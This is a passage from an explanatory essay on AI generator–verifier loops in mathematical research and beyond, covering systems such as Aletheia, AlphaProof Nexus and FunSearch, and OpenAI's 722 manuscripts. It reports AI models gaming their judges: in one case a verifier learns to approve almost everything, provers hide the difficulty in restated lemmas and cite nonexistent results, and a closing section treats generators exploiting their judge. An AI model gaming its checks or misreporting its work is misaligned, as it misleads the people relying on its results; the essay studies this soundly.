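The highest human score on that Putnam was 90. On IMO-ProofBench, DeepSeek's own experts graded its model, while the other models' results came from the benchmark's creators, so differences between graders could affect the comparison. The in-house comparison is even less reliable because DeepSeek had trained its generator to satisfy this kind of verifier, and the rival models had no such training.

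The contest results also required a very large search, in which the final model both wrote and checked the proofs. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses and wrote a revision for every pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds, so a hard problem could require 8,192 revisions.

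The experts' grades also test the verifier. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs that fully solved contest problems had passed all 64 checks, and that for the unsolved problems the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. The three contests contain only 24 problems, but these results are good evidence that the verifier had learned something about correctness and not just about its generator's style.

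### Training without outside answers

A pair can also train on its own judgements alone. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one set of parameters served as both generator and verifier, and the verifier used a checklist to judge whether each response met the user's requirements. Expected reward can then rise either because the responses improve or because the verifier becomes more lenient. Without extra safeguards, the verifier came to answer "Yes" for almost every checklist item. Performance on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

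Sharing parameters doesn't always lead the verifier to approve everything. Cai and colleagues' generator and discriminator also share a model, and separating them lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 39.4%. But their discriminator is rewarded only for identifying the expert answer or declaring a tie, so approving everything earns no reward.

*CoVerRL* (2026) replaces the answer key with a majority vote. The generator answers each question several times, and the verifier learns to tell the most common answer from the others. The verifier then helps filter out questions where the majority seems to be wrong. In tests on three models, the method produced more accurate labels than voting alone, and more than 90% of the rewards were correct. It depends on the majority being right often enough for the verifier to learn what a good solution looks like.

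Chen and Pan reduced the need for outside judgement in a different way. They let the image model's judge change for the first 250 steps and then froze it. After that, outside scorers rated only one image in 16, mostly images on which the frozen judge disagreed with a version that kept changing. The program used these ratings to correct the frozen judge's other scores. On two benchmarks and with two image generators, this worked better than having the outside scorers rate every image. The outside scorers are themselves models of human preferences, so they keep the judge close to what people tend to like, which may be enough for images.

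## What have these loops achieved on unsolved mathematics?

An unsolved problem has no known answer to check against, so a claimed solution is only as trustworthy as the discriminator that approved it. Discriminators have included programs that calculate a score, the proof checker Lean, and language models that read a proof much as a referee would.

### Programs that calculate a score

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, pairs a language model with a scoring program. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. There are 6,561 lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, and a cap set is a collection of these lists that contains no line. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be.

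FunSearch's language model doesn't write down a cap set. It writes a short program that gives each list a priority. A fixed program then goes through the lists in that order and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The loop has four steps:

1. The system takes a few high-scoring priority programs from a database and shows them to the language model.
2. The model writes a new program that tries to improve on them.
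3. The system runs the new program and counts the lists in the resulting cap set.
4. It stores the program with its score, or discards it if it crashed.

After many repetitions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists; the largest previously known had 496. A computer can check this set almost instantly, because 512 lists make 130,816 pairs and the line through any two lists contains only one other list. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, edits longer programs in a similar loop.

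The cap set is certainly valid, but it doesn't rule out one with 513 elements. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, observes that such systems work best when the objective is a computable number. Many open questions require a proof instead, and there is no obvious way to score a partial proof.

### Proofs that Lean checks

Lean is a language in which people and programs write proofs that a computer can check. Each proof step is a command called a tactic. Lean tracks the remaining goals, and the proof is complete when none are left. A writer can skip a goal with `sorry`, so a finished proof must not contain `sorry`.

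DeepMind's AlphaProof learned through reinforcement learning to search for sequences of tactics, much as AlphaZero learned to search for moves in Go. Lean checked the proofs, as the rules of Go determine who wins a game. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are not unsolved, however, because the people who set them already know the solutions.

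Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, moved on to open problems. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts with a Lean file that states a theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file. Lean compiles it after every turn, and Gemini uses any error message to guide its next edit. Gemini can also send a gap in the proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.

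Lean cannot show which of two unfinished proofs is more promising, so the system used a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to compare them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. It then converted the comparisons into Elo ratings and used those to choose which proofs to develop. Flash is a fallible discriminator, but it only guided the search, and the final proof still had to pass Lean's check.

The researchers ran the system on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

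A basic version, with only Gemini and Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. But Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the versions only on problems that the full system had already solved, so they didn't measure how the basic version would have done on the other 344.

In a sample of the problems that the system failed to solve, many of the highest-rated unfinished proofs put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited this. Others relied on supposedly established results that turned out not to exist. Gemini 3.0 Flash had rated these proofs above other attempts. Lean could not accept them as finished because the gaps were still marked `sorry`.

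### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Erdős problem 125 is an example. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive density, which roughly means that they make up a positive share of all whole numbers.

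The first Lean version used natural density, the value that the share approaches as one counts further. But the share might never settle on one value, in which case someone could answer "no" without showing that the sums ever become rare. After AlphaProof Nexus found a proof for this version, the researchers changed the question to use lower density, which is roughly the lowest level the share keeps returning to. The system then proved that the lower density is zero.

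A similar problem arose with a question by the mathematician Ben Green about functions on certain groups. The system solved it for functions with real values, but Green explained that he had meant complex values. The researchers then used numerical methods to find a possible counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that it worked.

Gemini translated the conjectures about integer sequences into Lean. Before the system could try to prove a conjecture, it had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. This catches some translation errors, but a definition can give the right first terms and wrong later ones. The researchers also reviewed the 44 successful cases by hand.

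In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations go wrong. In their system, one agent translates theorems into Lean and another translates the proofs. They tested the first agent on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science.

| Language model | Statements that Lean accepts | Statements that also keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 57.3% |
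| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.3% | 61.5% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the language model, Lean accepted 142 of the statements, but 54 of those failed the review of their meaning. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, kept the meaning of only about 29% of the theorems when it used the same model. The second agent, which completes proofs, finished about 83% of 248 when given a correct formal statement and an informal proof.

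Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether the translated statements kept their meaning, so the rates in the last column are estimates by a discriminator that can make mistakes. The benchmark includes reference translations, but a program often can't prove within the time limit that two correct translations are equivalent. Even with a formal system, someone or something must still check that the statement has the intended meaning, although a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

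### Aletheia: a verifier that reads ordinary proofs

Most research mathematics has never been translated into Lean, which limits the results that a formal prover can build on. DeepMind's Aletheia avoids this restriction by writing and checking proofs in ordinary language. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that examines it, and a reviser that tries to repair it. The loop continues until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

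Although all three parts use the same kind of language model, the researchers found that the verifier could recognise flaws the generator had missed if it examined the final solution separately from the reasoning that had produced it. They suggest two possible reasons. Training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when it has to give an answer, or a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion seem more probable. They did not determine which explanation is right.

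Aletheia can also report that it found no solution. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. It therefore solved at most about half of the set, but a mathematician using it would have fewer wrong proofs to read. It answered 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems and scored 98.3% on those 29. With the same underlying model, it did better on both sets than DeepMind's Deep Think system, even when Deep Think used more computation.

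The verifier can't judge a proof that relies on a published theorem unless it can check whether the theorem exists. Models without internet access often cited papers that don't exist. Training Aletheia to use search greatly reduced this, but subtler errors remained. In one case, Aletheia cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

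In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open in a database maintained by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the results of each stage in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Solutions that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Solutions that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
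| Technically correct solutions | 63 |
| Correct solutions to the intended problem | 13 |
| Seemingly novel solutions | 5 |

Of the 200 solutions the verifier approved, 63 were right, a precision of 31.5%. Thirteen of them solved the intended problem, or 6.5% of those approved. Most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant fields and worked quickly, so some of these judgements may be wrong.

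Low precision is expected when few candidates are right, as earlier calculations showed. The team could not grade everything the verifier rejected, but we can estimate the minimum rate at which it approved wrong solutions. If Aletheia's attempts at the 488 other problems were all wrong, the verifier approved wrong solutions to 137 of 625 problems, or about 22%. If some of those attempts were right, the rate was higher.

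The verifier still cut the number of problems that people had to examine by 70%. The initial graders then narrowed the 212 solutions to 27 for the experts.

Fifty solutions were technically correct but solved the wrong problem. Aletheia often chose a valid meaning of a technical term that differed from the one on Bloom's site. In other cases, the problem itself was flawed. For example, Erdős stated problem 75 incorrectly in one of his papers, and the database copied it accurately. A formal proof checker would also have accepted proofs of the wrong statements.

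Of the 13 solutions to the intended problems, eight were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these there and apparently rediscovered the other three. The researchers warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without attribution. One of the rediscovered solutions was for a problem almost identical to one in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Checking the literature took more effort than checking the proofs, and it reduced the number of seemingly novel solutions from nine to five.

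The experts thought none of the five would justify a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The most interesting was problem 1051, which asks whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational if its terms shrink fast enough. Mathematicians later worked with Aletheia to generalise the result. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised the resulting paper in 8,513 lines of Lean, so this solution no longer depends on a language model's judgement.

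*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

### First Proof

A fairer test would use clearly stated problems whose solutions nobody has published. In *First Proof*, released on 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research. They kept their proofs private until 13 February.

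Aletheia returned solutions to six of the ten questions and none to the other four. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that the experts they consulted unanimously considered five of the solutions correct. Five of seven experts approved the sixth, and the other two thought it left out too much detail.

This result comes from the better of two attempts at each question, by versions of Aletheia with different underlying models. The verifiers approved six solutions from each version. Four were correct from one version and five from the other, for a total of nine out of 12. People chose the preferred solution to each question, so six out of ten overstates what either version could do alone.

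Nine out of 12 is still much better than the 31.5% in the Erdős study. The researchers attribute the difference to improvements in the agent and the underlying models. The choice of questions probably helped too, because each had a known proof, whereas some of the Erdős conjectures may be false or far beyond current methods.

Question 7 had appeared in a book as an open problem before the organisers solved it. Aletheia used more than ten times as much computation on it as on any earlier problem, partly because the verifier rejected so many attempts. One version of Aletheia found a correct proof. The other version's verifier approved a proof with a critical flaw, which remained after an additional check led to a revision.

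The organisers didn't grade the answers in this first round, so the Aletheia team recruited its own experts, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google. OpenAI also tried the questions with an internal model, and Liu reports that experts judged about five of its solutions correct. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the organisers' second set of questions, a formal benchmark for which they graded the answers themselves.

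### The AI co-mathematician

DeepMind's next system gives a human mathematician a larger role. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace in which the mathematician and a coordinating agent agree on a research question and goals. The coordinator assigns each goal to other agents, which search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewing agents check the work. If they can't agree that a step is sound, the system marks it in the draft for the mathematician to examine.

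The system doesn't use Lean, and Zheng and colleagues describe all its proofs as "purely informal". They suggest adding Aletheia and AlphaProof. In early tests, the system helped mathematicians solve some open problems and find overlooked papers. It also scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the highest of any system evaluated at the time. But those questions have known answers, so the score is weak evidence that its reviewers can recognise a correct proof of something new.

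### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that its model formalised all ten solutions in Lean. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, along with a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. Liu notes that critics disputed whether the formal statement of the result matched the informal one.

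On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An unreleased model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the company published the results it considered significant enough. This time, only about 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A company representative told the news site Retraction Watch that about half the results had appeared without full verification.

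The share was much higher in theoretical computer science, where Chen and colleagues found that only 22 of 121 problems lacked a complete Lean proof. They used Turing Agent to work on some of those 22 and highlight three successes. The exact statement matters for one of them, because Turing Agent proved a theorem about number systems where adding 1 to itself never gives 0, such as the fractions, while the manuscript's full result concerns systems where doing so a prime number of times gives 0, as in arithmetic modulo 5. OpenAI's Lean files already contained the main argument for the case Turing Agent proved.

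Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Researchers have since used OSVerify to find more mistakes. In this tool, one agent proposes possible errors in a proof and another decides whether each is real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify found significant mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the researchers examined, and that human experts confirmed these mistakes. Liu, who works with the group that built the tool, adds that the main conclusions survived revision. The 11 preprints all concerned prominent problems, so they may not be typical of the whole collection.

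OSVerify can miss mistakes too. The researchers tested it on attempted proofs of First Proof questions, using a deliberately weak language model and allowing it to reject no more than 5% of correct proofs. OSVerify rejected 58% of the incorrect proofs, compared with 36% for a majority vote among 16 ordinary checks. Training the second agent raised OSVerify's rate to 62%. A stronger model would probably do better, but a proof that passes such a check still needs expert review.

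Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which would make it easier to judge how selective the release was.

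Some papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean proof would settle whether the formal theorem was true, but it might be no easier to understand. When an AI system solved Erdős problem 728 in Lean, a mathematician had to write a separate explanation of the proof, with help from ChatGPT.

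Liu also describes a much larger claim from November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. He released a Lean proof, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with only a short explanatory note. No one could read a proof that long line by line, but mathematicians could run Lean on it themselves and read the much shorter statement and definitions to check that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis.

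## Do these loops support more general reasoning?

Law, medicine and business strategy have no equivalent of Lean, so a loop in these fields needs people, experiments or learned models to judge its candidates. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks this can work if a model can tell its own good outputs from its bad ones, because it can then produce many outputs, score them and train on the best. He writes that "autonomous learning basically requires there to be a generator-discriminator gap in the domain" (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, 2025).

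In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an important point but argues that judging doesn't have to be easier than producing, as long as the model can pick out useful outputs. The earlier arithmetic supports him, since a model that answered 90% of questions correctly gained from filtering even though only 70% of its judgements were right.

A comment under Mowshowitz's post describes the process in more detail. Pope almost certainly wrote it, since it clarifies his remark about the gap.

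1. Train a model on some data. Its outputs will vary in quality about as much as the data do.
2. Find a judge that can tell the better outputs from the worse ones. It can be a person, another model, or a program that runs each output and scores the result.
3. Draw outputs until the judge has approved enough of them.
4. Train a new model on the approved outputs, and repeat.

If the judge is itself a version of the model, each round may also produce a better judge.

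Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each round of judging triples the odds that an accepted answer is right, so accuracy rises from 20% to 43%, then 69%, then 87%. But this assumes the judge is equally likely to catch every wrong answer. If it always accepts the same kinds of answer and rejects the others, the first round removes everything it can detect, and accuracy stays at 43%.

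The comment predicts such a plateau in most fields, because the judge's scores eventually stop reflecting how good an output is. Board games are an extreme exception because the rules always determine who won. Even there, beating a weak opponent proves little, so self-play programs test each new version against a variety of older ones. Proofs are another exception. But people have no easy, reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better.

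Mowshowitz, who apparently wrote a reply, accepts most of this but is more worried about the result. The judge can be a different model from the generator, so what matters is the best judge available. Repeated training then produces a generator that maximises that judge's score, even where the score is wrong. To get past the plateau, the new generator has to help people build a better judge. He expects flaws in the early judges to carry over to later generations and probably grow.

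### Judgement without an outside check

Byrnes thinks Pope's condition leaves out an important part of human reasoning, which is the ability to tell whether an idea is plausible and fits with what we already know. This ability improves with practice. It lets a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, even without a proof checker.

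He divides intellectual progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Selection can rely on new evidence or on an internal sense of what is plausible. Evolution relies on evidence alone, so it works only where an enormous amount of trial and error is possible. Human research usually uses both, and researchers need a sense of plausibility even to decide which experiments to run.

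One objection is that moral philosophy, economics and military strategy have progressed slowly because they lack reliable outside checks. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but overstated, because some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. This shows that judgement helps people use evidence well, but it doesn't show how far judgement can go without evidence.

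In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that the publicly available models could judge plausibility but couldn't build on their judgements for long. A person who notices a mistaken belief can drop it permanently, while a model's correction lasts only for the current conversation unless developers train it again. DeepSeekMath-V2 has since narrowed this gap, because its verifier's judgements of new proofs became training data for the next verifier. But its training started with expert grades, and models trained on their own judgements with less outside help often became worse judges.

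### What a learned checker must guarantee

Balcan and colleagues work out how good a learned checker of individual steps has to be. Their theory also covers tasks outside mathematics, such as learning which steps in a travel plan a particular person would accept. During training, an expert must say which steps are correct, and the rules that the checker could learn must include the expert's own rule.

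The generator can be weak, but not hopeless. It is "α-good" for a problem if it has at least a probability $\alpha$ of producing a correct next step from any correct partial solution it reaches. Suppose this holds for a share $\gamma$ of problems. The finished system draws candidates for each step until the checker accepts one, and says "I don't know" if too many fail. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, training produces a system for which

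$$\Pr(\text{wrong solution}) \le \epsilon_s,$$

$$\Pr(\text{"I don't know"}) \le (1 - \gamma) + \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s + \delta.$$

$\epsilon_s$ depends on how often the checker accepts wrong steps while it is learning, and $\epsilon_c$ on how often it rejects right ones. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, $\epsilon_c$ is 0.05, and $\epsilon_s$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, the system gives a wrong solution to at most 1% of problems and gives up on at most 27%.

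The weaker the generator, the harder it is to keep $\epsilon_s$ small. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the generator gets each one right 1% of the time. The checker then has to reject around 99 wrong candidates for every right one. If it accepted every right step and 1% of wrong ones, only about half of the accepted steps would be right. For the whole solution to be right 99% of the time, it could accept only about 1 in 200,000 wrong steps.

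Several weak generators can together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Balcan and colleagues require only that, at each step, at least one generator has a reasonable chance of getting it right, so one might handle the calculus in a solution and another the geometry.

Requiring the checker never to accept a wrong step, even while learning, is safest but can make learning extremely slow. Suppose there are a million possible rules, each forbidding a different single solution. A checker that must never accept the forbidden solution has to reject every solution that might be it, so it could wrongly reject 999,999 solutions before it learns the rule. If it may accept one wrong solution, it can accept everything until an expert corrects it, and that correction identifies the rule.

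How much it helps to let the checker accept a wrong step depends on the set of rules. In the worst case for a million rules, Balcan and colleagues' upper bound on the total number of mistakes falls from 999,999 to 1,413 if the checker may accept one wrong step, and to 181 if it may accept two. But some sets of that size are easy to learn without accepting any wrong steps. If the rules differ only in which of 20 moves a puzzle allows, the checker can reject each move until it is shown to be allowed, so it makes at most 20 mistakes.

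They also prove a lower bound for checkers that learn only from records of a perfect checker's decisions. A perfect checker never rejects a correct step, so the records don't show what a generator does after such a rejection. The proof uses a generator that often responds to the rejection of a correct step by proposing a wrong step that almost never appears in the records. A learned checker will sometimes reject a correct step, and may then accept the wrong step that follows.

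If $d$ measures the complexity of the possible rules and $m$ is the number of training examples, such a checker must either reject correct work at a rate that more data can't reduce, or produce wrong solutions at a rate of at least about $d/m$. Training on the consequences of the checker's own decisions lowers the rate of wrong solutions to about $1/m$. With $d = 50$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the two rates of wrong solutions are roughly 0.5% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof covers a specially constructed case, so learning from records may work well with other generators.

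The expert doesn't always have to label partial solutions. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data list them all, a program can do the labeling by checking whether a partial solution matches the start of a listed one. This might work for a puzzle, but nobody could list every good legal argument or business plan.

### Visual puzzles and medical scans

Saeed and colleagues tested a loop called GenVerOpt on tasks that are hard to put into words. In one, the system has to choose the picture that completes a sequence. The puzzle supplies the possible answers, so the system doesn't need a generator. It puts each option in the gap, and a trained verifier scores the result. The test measures how well the verifier works, as Saeed and colleagues acknowledge, but not whether the system can come up with a good answer.

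They trained the verifier on 852 puzzles of other types and 32 of the type in the test, then tested it on 379 new ones. They report that it beat people and every other AI system they tried. People get about 56% of puzzles like these right, and guessing gets about 25%.

The other systems had different preparation. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned the open models LLaVA and DeepSeek on the puzzles, but gave the closed models only four examples in the prompt. The fairest comparison is with specialised puzzle-solving models, which the researchers trained from scratch on the same data as GenVerOpt. The human participants presumably hadn't practised on hundreds of similar puzzles.

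The medical tasks test the whole loop. The generator proposes two outlines of a prostate tumour, the verifier scores both, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to produce the higher-scoring one. This repeats for each new scan, so the generator keeps learning while it works on a single patient. Before this stage, the generator and verifier train on other organs and tumours and on 64 labelled prostate scans.

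| Hours of optimisation | Performance score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38.2 |
| 8 | 47.6 |
| 16 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 61.3 |
| 28 | 62.2 |
| 32 | 61.7 |

These are averages over 24 scans and vary by about 5 points between runs, but the gain is still clear. The system doesn't see an expert's outline of the new scan, so its improvement must come from the verifier's scores. The score was only 41.7 when Saeed and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning with more joint training of the generator and verifier, and 53.8 when the generator learned from the score of one outline at a time instead of comparing two.

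The full system did about as well as a trained clinician. But it took around 26 hours on a graphics processor, though it could work on 24 scans at once. An ordinary network outlines a tumour in a single pass, so comparing the system with such networks doesn't show whether the loop is the best use of that much computation.

A verifier can also learn about structure if its training examples include relevant mistakes. In work on tracing blood vessels in the liver, Saeed and colleagues added examples with artificially broken vessels, and the verifier learned to penalise gaps. The finished system connected branches to the right parent vessels slightly more often than a human expert did.

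Another task was to align two kinds of prostate scan. A fixed formula scored each alignment by how well the images and selected regions matched. GenVerOpt still did better than leading alternatives when measured using landmarks that the formula hadn't used. Together, the medical results are good evidence that a loop can help without an exact check. But each task was narrow, and experts had already defined what counted as a good answer.

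### A judging system for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a broader test of visual reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A solver that writes its rule as a program can check it against the example pairs. This catches many errors, but a wrong rule can fit all the examples and still fail on the new grid.

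In February 2026, a system by Johan Land, in which language models produced candidate answers and judged them, scored 72.9% on this test. The extra judging may have helped the models available then, but better single models soon scored above 90% without such a system. Judging can still play a part in these newer models, because developers often train such models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models can test several ideas in a single chain of reasoning.

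### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or sharpen them?

Training with a verifier makes a model more likely to answer correctly on its first attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also enables a model to solve new problems by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that it could already produce before training.

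Suppose a model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set, and a 1% chance for each problem in the other half. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Accuracy on the first attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 500 attempts per problem, the original model solves more than 99% of the problems and the trained model only 50%. Song and colleagues saw a similar loss of coverage when they trained models on their own filtered answers.

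One reply is that attempts can reach the right final answer by luck or bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its final answer was right and a language model judged its reasoning correct. On some mathematics tests, the trained model then stayed ahead of the base model even when both had many attempts. This result depends on the judge being reliable.

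Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

The distinction between creating and sharpening becomes less clear for long solutions. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts. Training that makes every step reliable only sharpens the individual steps, but the model can then solve a problem it would almost never have solved before.

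Reinforcement learning can create abilities in games, as it did for AlphaZero from a random start. But language models start by imitating human text, and Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this can hold them back. They trained one program from scratch to play Go on a small board. They trained another to imitate strong players first, then improved it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from what it had learned from them. The program trained from scratch won 66% of its games against the other when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was stricter.

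Developers often use the same kind of penalty with language models to stop them from producing high-scoring gibberish. Han and colleagues expect that, without the penalty, both Go programs would eventually play equally well. Training a language model from scratch this way isn't practical, because random text would hardly ever earn a reward. Han and colleagues suggest starting with artificial tasks that use a much smaller vocabulary.

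Another test measured whether reasoning skills transferred to unfamiliar programming languages. In one obscure language, six models averaged only 12% on simple tasks such as printing two letters or sorting a short list. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, did much better than the others. With ten examples in the prompt, it printed two-letter words correctly 65.5% of the time but sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. The models are old and o1 differed from the rest in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that such training transfers.

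### Scoring answers with rubrics

Byrnes passed on a claim that early reasoning models had improved at science but become slightly worse at poetry, though he wasn't sure it was right. If skills learned on checkable problems don't transfer well, developers need a way to train directly on tasks without exact answers. One approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

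$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for not claiming to know the cause, and 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 0.8. Checking each item is easier than judging the whole answer, and a doctor can inspect the list.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such scores for reinforcement learning in medicine and science. Its models did better on a medical test than models trained on a single overall rating from a judge. But that test also uses rubrics, so models that have learned to satisfy rubrics have an advantage.

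A rubric still requires a good judge. In the checklist experiment described earlier, the verifier learned to mark almost every item as met, while the model became worse at following instructions. A rubric can also be incomplete, so an answer about chest pain could meet all three criteria and still recommend a dangerous dose of a drug.

### World models and external checkers

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes a different kind of generator and judge. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a learned world model predicts their consequences, and a cost function scores the result. The system then adjusts the actions to lower the cost. The predictions use an abstract description of the world that leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

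This is still a loop of proposing and judging, and it resembles DENDRAL's use of a program that predicted the spectrum of each candidate molecule. It differs from a typical language-model verifier mainly in that it judges a proposal by predicting what would happen. The system can then learn by comparing that prediction with what does happen. This is promising for physical tasks, where feedback arrives quickly, but it helps less with a business strategy that may take years to succeed or fail. Someone must also still specify a cost function that captures what people want.

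Subbarao Kambhampati's group found that GPT-4 was often a poor critic of its own plans. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues propose keeping the language model as a generator but leaving the final decision to conventional programs. A set of external critics sends objections back to the model until none remain. For a trip plan, one program might check the budget and another whether the connections are possible, while a language model judges style.

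If the programs are sound, any plan they approve will meet the formal requirements, even if the generator is unreliable. Language models can help people write those requirements, but people have to check them. For example, a program that uses last year's train timetable will approve trips that are no longer possible.

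## What happens when the generator learns to exploit its judge?

A learned judge makes mistakes, so choosing its highest-scoring candidate favours candidates it overrates as well as good ones. Even if the judge's errors across five answers average zero, the highest score tends to be too high.

| Answer | True quality | Judge's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| B | 7 | +1 | 8 |
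| C | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 5 | +4 | 9 |
| E | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The judge picks D, although D is worse than the average answer. The judge's scores still have a correlation of 0.49 with quality, so it would look useful in a test on typical answers. But only the highest-scoring answer is selected, and that is the one the judge is most likely to have greatly overrated.

The judge can give wrong answers high scores, and choosing from more answers or training the generator on the scores makes such mistakes more likely. The chosen answers also become less like the judge's training data, so the judge has less basis for scoring them.

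*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that ordinary random noise in the judge's scores would not make answers worse on average. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average is typically 2 points better than average, so higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the judge must make rare large errors or become less accurate on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

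### A gold-standard model in place of people

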